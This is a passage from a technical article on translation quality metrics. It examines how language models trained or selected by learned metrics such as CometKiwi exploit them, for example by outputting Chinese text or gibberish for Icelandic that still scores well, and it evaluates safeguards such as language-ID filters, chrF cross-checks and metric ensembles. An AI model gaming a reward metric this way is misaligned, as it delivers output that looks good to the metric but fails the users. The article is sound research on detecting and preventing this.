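Dividing by the standard deviation means that even a small difference in metric score can have a strong effect if the eight rewards are close together. The team tried BLEU, CometKiwi-XL and the sum of the two as the reward. These are the English-to-Chinese results for the 7B model:

| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET |
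|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

When CometKiwi-XL was the only reward, BLEU fell by 8 points and XCOMET rose by almost 10. Adding BLEU to the reward lowered XCOMET by 3 points but gave the best BLEU score. But a 3B model that started from a much lower BLEU score gained 8 points when trained with CometKiwi-XL, so this reward doesn't always lower BLEU.

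Tan and colleagues reproduced the 7B training and got a BLEU score of 27.8 and an XCOMET score of 78.0. An ordinary 7B Qwen2.5 model scored 35.2 and 73.6. This may not be a strict before-and-after comparison, because the 35.2 comes from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, while Feng and colleagues started from the base version. Best-of-N selection with 1,024 candidates from the ordinary model scored 35.4 on BLEU and 79.1 on XCOMET, slightly higher than the reproduced training's 78.0.

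One likely reason for the difference is that training can move the output further from the original model than selection can. Selecting among 1,024 candidates limits the divergence to 5.93 nats. Feng and colleagues set the usual penalty on divergence to zero, so nothing in the reward kept the trained model close to the original. The selection experiment also used a smaller estimator, CometKiwi-22, as its reward, which may have contributed to the difference.

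Neither team had people rate the trained models' translations, so the lower BLEU scores could mean freer wording, worse translation or both. English-to-Chinese translation is also poorly suited to detecting drift into Chinese, because Chinese is the target language.

Feng and colleagues also trained on Icelandic, along with other Germanic languages and Chinese, using COMET-22 as the reward. They take the steady rise in scores as a sign that the method works for low-resource languages. However, the evidence for Icelandic consists of scores from COMET-22, which was the reward, and XCOMET, a metric from the same family. Learned metric scores also rose steadily in the Icelandic selection experiment while BLEU and chrF++ fell. The same failure is less likely here because COMET-22 uses a reference, but the NLLB-200 result shows that it can't be ruled out. A chrF++ curve or a count of outputs by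 language would be much better evidence.

### Systems that competed at WMT25

Metric tuning also affects public rankings. Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level comparison on a smaller group of translation systems that had probably not been tuned to metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. These are the average agreements with human ratings for the 14 language pairs with references:

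| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |

The gap between chrF and COMET-22 shrank by about 80%, more likely because tuned systems had inflated COMET-22 scores than because the smaller group was easier to rank. If the group had been easier to rank, chrF should have improved too, and it didn't.

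Sentinel-cand improved most, although it takes only the translation as input and is an unlikely target for tuning. Perhaps tuned systems share a style that learned metrics generally overrate. CometKiwi-22 hardly improved, so tuning explains little of its poor agreement with people. The averages combine large and small languages and don't show whether tuning made any system switch languages.

The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned of a bias towards re-ranked systems, which was also hard to avoid. The organisers had included prompted language models as judges partly to reduce this bias, but then learned that some teams had used the same kind of judge as a reward.

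The scores in that ranking also hint at what tuning could do where a metric misjudges the language variety. For three systems, none of them a competition entry built for the task, the scores were:

| System | CometKiwi-XL, Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 as judge, Egyptian Arabic | CometKiwi-XL, Czech | GPT-4.1 as judge, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 84.5 | 0.633 | 91.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.592 | 60.5 | 0.593 | 75.0 |
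| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.596 | 61.6 | 0.572 | 67.9 |

In Czech, CometKiwi-XL and the judge both scored Gemini well ahead. In Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi-XL scored it below two much smaller models, while the judge, whose prompt named the target language, still scored it far ahead. If the smaller models wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as WMT25 systems often did, and Gemini didn't, CometKiwi-XL could not have penalised them for it. This explanation is a guess, because the scores don't record which variety each system wrote. If it is right, tuning a system on CometKiwi-XL would have pushed it towards the wrong variety.

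The UvA-MT team calibrated the probabilities of Google's Gemma 3 12B against quality estimates. The resulting system ranked well above plain Gemma 3 12B in Czech and Egyptian Arabic but did much worse in Bhojpuri, where its chrF++ score was 9.7, against 27.9 for plain Gemma. A score that low could come from text in another script, nonsense or missing output, and chrF++ doesn't distinguish between these causes.

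## Trials of safeguards

A program can guard against wrong-language winners by checking the language of every candidate before it compares their scores. With CometKiwi-22 as the quality estimator, it would keep

$$y^* = \underset{y_i\,:\;P(t\mid y_i)\,\ge\,\theta}{\arg\max}\; \text{CometKiwi}(x, y_i)$$

Here t is the target language, P(t | y_i) is the probability that language identification software assigns to t for candidate y_i, and θ is a threshold. A Chinese candidate is then excluded, however high its score.

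Zouhar and colleagues similarly recommend that people comparing translation systems set the COMET score of every blank or wrong-language translation to 0 before averaging, and also check the output with BLEU or chrF. They did not test how well this works, and mistakes by the language-identification software could distort the comparison. If it wrongly rejects 3% of one system's translations, each scoring 0.85, that system's average falls by about 0.026. According to Lavie and colleagues, a COMET-22 difference of 0.017 is usually enough for human raters to find one system better.

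In best-of-N selection, giving a candidate a score of 0 has the same effect as removing it, unless every candidate fails the check. In that case all the scores are equal, and the program must use another rule to choose.

No published trial seems to have tested filtered best-of-N selection in a low-resource language pair. Tan and colleagues used no filter in their Icelandic experiment, and the later experiments with their method covered no low-resource language. The closest evidence comes from training. When He and colleagues excluded candidates that were in the wrong language or had an implausible length, NLLB-200's BLEURT score rose instead of collapsing. For Icelandic, it is still an open question how accurate the filtering software is and what would remain after the Chinese text was removed.

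### How many wrong-language candidates get through

Suppose 0.2% of candidates are in the wrong language and the check misses a tenth of them, so 0.02% of all candidates are wrong-language ones that get through. If such a candidate is always selected when present, the output is in the wrong language 18.5% of the time at N = 1,024, compared with 87% without the check. Getting this below 5% would require the check to miss at most one wrong-language candidate in 40.

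Chinese in place of Icelandic should be easy to detect with a script check, which counts the letters from each writing system, but the exact rule matters. In the published Icelandic example, the winner at N = 1,024 is almost entirely Chinese. In the winner at N = 256, only about a sixth of the characters are Chinese, so a check that only requires most letters to be Latin would accept it. A check that rejects any output containing a Chinese character would catch both, but it would also reject a good Icelandic translation that gives a Chinese name in its original script.

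A script check can't help when the model switches to Danish or English, so the program also needs language identification. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) describe a tool for this in *GlotLID*. It covers 1,665 languages, and a later version has over 2,000 labels. The tool averages vectors for the words in a text and for their sequences of two to five characters, then computes a probability for each language. If no language reaches the threshold, the result is "undetermined". Kargaran and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, because tools of this type labelled far fewer texts at 0.7. A very strict filter would therefore discard a lot of correct Icelandic along with the Chinese.

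In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) compared GlotLID with their own tool, which covers 194 languages and has an extra label for text that isn't in any language. These are some of the recall figures. Recall is the share of text in each language that got the right label, and a filter would discard the rest.

| Text | OpenLID-v3 | GlotLID | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, clean translated sentences | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
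| Danish, Wikipedia | 93.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Croatian, parliamentary debates | 79.2% | 90.5% | 77.2% |
| Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian | 74.2% | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Serbian in Latin script, parliamentary debates | 53.8% | 31.6% | 28.8% |
| Serbian in Latin script, Twitter users | 30.9% | 24.5% | 0% |

The output of a decent translation model should resemble the clean sentences more than the tweets, so the bottom rows are probably too pessimistic for this purpose. Serbian also does badly because it is so close to Bosnian and Croatian. In a sample of errors on parliamentary debates, about a fifth of the texts had nothing that clearly marked them as one language rather than another. A developer who wants Serbian in Latin script could accept all three labels, which would discard much less good Serbian but let real Croatian through.

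Requiring both tools to agree generally reduced wrong acceptances, but it sometimes removed much of the data, including 45% of the Venetian samples. On the Twitter data, the two tools never agreed.

Fedorova and colleagues give no separate figure for Icelandic, but their Wikipedia test includes it. GlotLID labelled 2.5% of the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish sentences as some other language. Even if every one of those labels had been Icelandic, the miss rate for a switch to one of these languages would be 2.5%, the one in 40 from the calculation above. This is encouraging, but Wikipedia is also a source of training data for such tools, so the miss rate may be higher on new text.

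A language identification check can fail completely for a language that the tool doesn't cover. An earlier version of OpenLID labelled 31% of the Occitan samples in one collection as Ligurian. Inspection showed that four of the seven translations in that part of the collection were in Francoprovençal, a related language missing from the tool. A filter for Francoprovençal based on this tool would reject every correct translation, and a filter for Ligurian would accept text in the wrong language. Knowles and colleagues warn more generally that good language identification may be unavailable in the low-resource settings where wrong-language output is the greater risk.

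### Names, loanwords and mixed text

Language identification tools struggle most with short texts. In Norwegian web text, they made mistakes on the name "Georg Johannes Toft", a delivery date, and a mostly Spanish phrase about building plots in a nature park in Spain, all of which could appear in a good translation. Such mistakes should matter little for the 100-word segments now common at WMT, but a program that translates headings or product listings would reject many correct candidates.

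Mixed text causes the opposite problem, because a tool that gives the whole text one label usually picks the main language. Fedorova and colleagues found two documents that mixed Norwegian Bokmål with another language, and both tools labelled them Bokmål. Two documents are weak evidence, but the tools' design makes this result likely. A program could label each phrase separately, but the tools are least reliable on short text.

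Mixing languages is sometimes correct. If a client asks for the blend of Hindi and English that people use online, a filter that accepts only Hindi could remove the best candidate translations. The check therefore has to depend on the request, and the developer has to decide in advance how much of another language to accept.

### What the filter leaves behind

A perfect filter would have removed the Chinese winner from the Icelandic example, but its replacement might have been no more useful. The best printed winner without Chinese is almost entirely nonsense, but a tool that assigns one language label to a whole text would probably still label it Icelandic.

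GlotLID and OpenLID rely on familiar words and character sequences, so they may accept invented words that have Icelandic letters and endings. OpenLID-v3 has a label for text that isn't a language, which might catch some nonsense, since the tool often applied it to ungrammatical run-on sentences in the parliamentary debates. But those sentences were real speech, so filtering by this label would also reject some good informal translations. Both tools also accepted three Bokmål documents full of wrong articles and missing verbs.

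After filtering leaves only Icelandic candidates, the estimator still has to rank a good translation, if there is one, above gibberish. CometKiwi-22 may well be able to do this, because it gave the gibberish low scores, but the example includes no score for a good Icelandic translation to confirm it.

A minimum score would help when all the candidates are bad. A minimum of 0.5, for instance, would have rejected every published winner that looked Icelandic. Together with the language filter, it would have left the program with nothing to return, which is the right outcome if the unpublished candidates were no better. The minimum is hard to choose, because one that works in German may reject good Icelandic or accept bad Hausa.

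### Watching chrF on a development set

A cross-check can reveal a problem before anyone uses the system. The developer runs the selection at several values of N on a development set (source texts with reference translations, set aside for testing) and compares chrF++ with the learned metrics. In the Icelandic experiment, chrF++ fell substantially while all the learned metrics rose, so this check would have revealed the problem.

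Tan and colleagues found that BLEU and chrF++ scores for the well-resourced pairs rose until N was about 16 to 32, then fell slightly. A small fall isn't a reason to worry, because these scores can drop even when people find the translations better.

Counting the winners in each language at each N would also help. This needs no reference translations, and freer paraphrasing can't explain a rise in Chinese winners.

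chrF++ is much less useful when the wrong language is closely related to the right one. Kumar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation*, studied translation between English or Hindi and three languages of northern and central India: Magahi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. All three share a script and much of their vocabulary with Hindi. They fine-tuned their models on 6,192 sentences and tested them on 1,012. These are three of their comparisons:

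| Output | chrF++ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi to Magahi, mT5-Large, with copying from the source | 41.43 | 18.09 |
| English to Magahi, Aya-101 | 43.26 | 35.77 |
| One Magahi sentence, better version | 45.92 | 23.12 |
| The same sentence with invented content | 44.94 | 12.63 |
| Another sentence, better version | 19.96 | 5.10 |
| The same sentence, worse version | 15.61 | 2.74 |

In the first pair of rows, chrF++ differs by less than two points while BLEU nearly doubles. The copied Hindi words share many characters with correct Magahi but match fewer of the word sequences in the reference. The second pair shows a similar pattern for invented content. The worse version changes a man who trained as an obstetrician into one who trained as a patient, yet chrF++ barely changes. In the third pair, both metrics fall, and Kumar and colleagues associate this kind of drop with poor translation or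 text in the wrong script.

Kumar and colleagues recommend looking at BLEU and chrF++ together. If chrF++ stays level or rises while BLEU drops sharply, the cause may be copying or invented content. They list repetition among the faults they examined, but none of their six patterns isolates it.

This is useful for spotting a possible problem, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The first pair of rows compares different models and different source languages, so copying may not explain the whole gap in BLEU. The study has no human ratings and prints only one example of each pattern. One of its supposed cases of copying is a translation from Magahi into Hindi, where the output should be in Hindi.

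BLEU also doesn't always add information. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) tested translation for languages such as Komi-Zyrian, Moksha and Erzya, and BLEU and chrF++ ranked its test conditions in the same order in every translation direction. The study's only reference is a free literary translation, so a high score mainly shows that a system chose the same words as that translator. Many low-resource languages have no better reference, and some have none.

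### Choosing by several unlike metrics

Instead of checking one metric against another afterwards, a program can use several of them to choose. Kovacs and colleagues did this with MBR decoding and added quality estimators to the mix. For each candidate h, every metric k gives a rank from 0 for the best of 128 candidates to 127 for the worst. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest average rank:

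$$y^* = \underset{h}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{rank}_k(h)$$

A Chinese candidate can do well on some metrics and still lose when ranks are averaged. Suppose five neural metrics rank it first (0) and four string-matching metrics rank it last (127). Its average rank is then 4 × 127 / 9, or about 56. A good Icelandic translation would easily beat that, but nonsense might too. The string-matching metrics can therefore exclude Chinese output without being able to identify good Icelandic translations.

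Human raters scored two such combinations in all six language pairs. They also scored a two-step method, which keeps the 32 best candidates according to MetricX-QE and then runs MBR decoding with MetricX. As before, these are MQM error scores, and lower is better:

| Language pair | Ordinary translation | Two-step, MetricX only | Average rank, neural metrics | Average rank, neural and string-matching metrics |
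|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.22 | 2.13 | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.49 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| All segments | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

The broadest combination reduced the error score by 16% overall. In Malayalam, selection by MetricX-QE alone had raised the error score to 2.60, but the combination lowered it to 1.31. This is the best evidence from human evaluation that any safeguard improves selection in lower-resource languages, although the gain in Hausa was not statistically significant.

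The metrics probably need to differ from one another. The two-step method with only MetricX did no better than the ordinary translation, as one would expect if both versions of MetricX make the same mistakes. The two-step design is unlikely to be the cause, because a two-step method with more varied metrics had an overall error score of 1.27. Adding string-matching metrics to the mixed neural ones hardly changed the overall result, so most of the benefit came from combining neural metrics with different weaknesses.

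String matching could still be useful against wrong-language output. Gemini 1.0 Pro translated these languages well, and raters found fewer errors in its ordinary output than in the human references, with overall scores of 1.52 and 1.80. Wrong-language candidates may have been too rare for string matching to matter. The translations also came from a single model, and only one rater judged each of them. The benefit might be larger or smaller for a weak model that writes nonsense in Icelandic.

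Combining metrics also takes more computation. In ordinary MBR decoding with 128 candidates, each metric requires 16,384 comparisons per source. The two-step method needs fewer because only 32 candidates go on to MBR decoding.

### Retraining on local ratings

More ratings might help a metric tell good Icelandic from bad, which a filter can't do. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics on the African-language ratings that WMT25 used. COMET-22 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.363 with the human scores. AfriCOMET-1.1, which has the same architecture but an encoder trained on more African text, reached 0.552. SSA-COMET, which added ratings from the African languages themselves, reached 0.630, well above chrF's 0.506.

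The better encoder seems to have contributed more than the ratings did. This is encouraging for languages with few rated translations, because collecting text is usually cheaper than paying bilingual raters. But SSA-COMET's extra training ratings come from the same collection as the test and share its protocol and kind of news text, so it would probably gain less on other material. Li and colleagues also report only its average, which could hide poor results in the hardest languages.

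A similar project covers India. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, collected over a million ratings and reduced them to 221,941 rated translations in 13 languages. These include Kashmiri, Dogri and Sindhi, which have almost no digital presence. Raters first had to answer at least six of ten reading questions correctly in the source language. The resulting metric, COMTAIL, matched human ratings better than earlier metrics did for translations involving Indian languages.

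Neither project tested whether its metric chooses better translations, and a metric can score translations well without choosing them well. In the human ratings from Kovacs and colleagues, Hausa translations chosen by MBR decoding with the older AfriCOMET had an error score of 1.17, against 1.02 for the ordinary translations. SSA-COMET also uses a reference translation. New text has none, so a program translating it could use SSA-COMET only for MBR decoding, with other candidates in place of the reference.

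Training on more ratings also can't enable a quality estimator like CometKiwi-22 to identify which language the user wanted. Retraining can help it score Icelandic more accurately, which makes good Icelandic candidates more likely to be chosen, but the program still needs a language filter.

### Synthetic errors and target-language labels

Developers can also add artificial bad translations to the training data. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, did this for failures that are rare in WMT ratings, including translations with too much or too little content, fluent but unrelated text, and missing punctuation. They don't mention wrong-language output, but they refer readers to the MetricX-24 paper, where these examples first appeared, for the complete list, so it remains unclear whether the training data for either version included it.

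Such examples don't guarantee that a metric will detect the fault. In the 2024 test by Knowles and colleagues, MetricX-24 gave some empty translations medium to high scores. The developers had included fluent but unrelated text among the examples, yet Lavie and colleagues list MetricX among the estimators that often gave high scores to translations that started faithfully and then departed from the source. Artificial errors probably help only if they closely resemble real ones.

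A developer could easily make wrong-language examples by pairing an English source with its Chinese translation and recording Icelandic as the requested language. But the metric's input must include the requested language. MetricX-25 allows this because each text in its input follows a label such as "Czech source" or "English (United Kingdom) translation". Juraska and colleagues added the labels so that the metric could recognise when it is correct to leave text untranslated and could handle translation between dialects.

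A language label helps a metric catch wrong-language output only if the training data include translations in a language other than the one on the label. Otherwise the label repeats what the text already shows. The developers' experiments don't isolate the effect of the labels. In the Chinese test from 2025, MetricX-25 scored all-English text above a mix of English and Chinese in 16 of 18 segments, so the labels didn't solve the problem there.

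Naming the target language in a large language model's prompt is easier because it requires no retraining. Results so far are mixed. GEMBA-ESA handled the German and Spanish tests perfectly but failed on all five Japanese-to-Chinese segments. Newer models lead the 2026 WMT comparison by a wide margin, though its published averages don't show how well they do in the smallest languages.

Running a large model on 1,024 candidates for every sentence would also take a lot of compute, and a model that gives many of them the same round number can't choose among them. It makes more sense to apply the language filter, pick a shortlist with an estimator that needs less compute, and then ask the large model whether each remaining candidate is a faithful translation into Icelandic. If the shortlist contained only nonsense, this wouldn't produce a good translation, but the model could at least reject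 every candidate.

### Fewer candidates or ordinary decoding

Generating fewer candidates is the safeguard that takes the least compute. In the earlier illustration, with 0.2% of candidates in the wrong language, a wrong-language candidate would be chosen only 1.6% of the time at N = 8. A filter that misses a tenth of wrong-language candidates would reduce this to 0.16%.

A developer gives up less quality than one might expect. These are the XCOMET scores that Tan and colleagues report for English to Chinese, together with the share of the total gain that the program had already achieved with eight candidates:

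| Qwen2.5 model | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 1,024 | Share of gain by N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 70.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 56% |
| 7B | 73.6 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 61% |
| 14B | 76.4 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 72% |
| 72B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 60% |

The share is between 83% and 89% when measured by ReMedy scores. So in this high-resource language pair, eight candidates gave more than half the benefit with less than 1% of the generation work. Part of the later gain may also come from metric interference, since XCOMET is closely related to CometKiwi-22.

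In Icelandic, selecting from only a few candidates (a small N) would probably have avoided the Chinese output but not the nonsense, because the selected translations printed for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 are all useless. A better translation model would help more there. In well-resourced language pairs, the 14B model with 8 to 16 candidates did better than a single translation from the 72B model and needed about a quarter of the memory. The Icelandic results are still a reason to choose the 72B model, because it was the only one whose chrF++ score did not fall substantially as the number of candidates increased.

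A developer who doesn't trust the metric at all can use ordinary decoding, which doesn't involve one. In the ratings from Kovacs and colleagues, ordinary decoding did better than selection by MetricX-QE in Malayalam, but worse than MBR decoding with MetricX in Hindi.

Ordinary decoding doesn't stop a model from switching languages, because a token from the wrong language can be the most likely one. The fallback translation therefore has to pass the language check too. If it fails, the program can try a stronger model or show the user a message that no usable translation is available.
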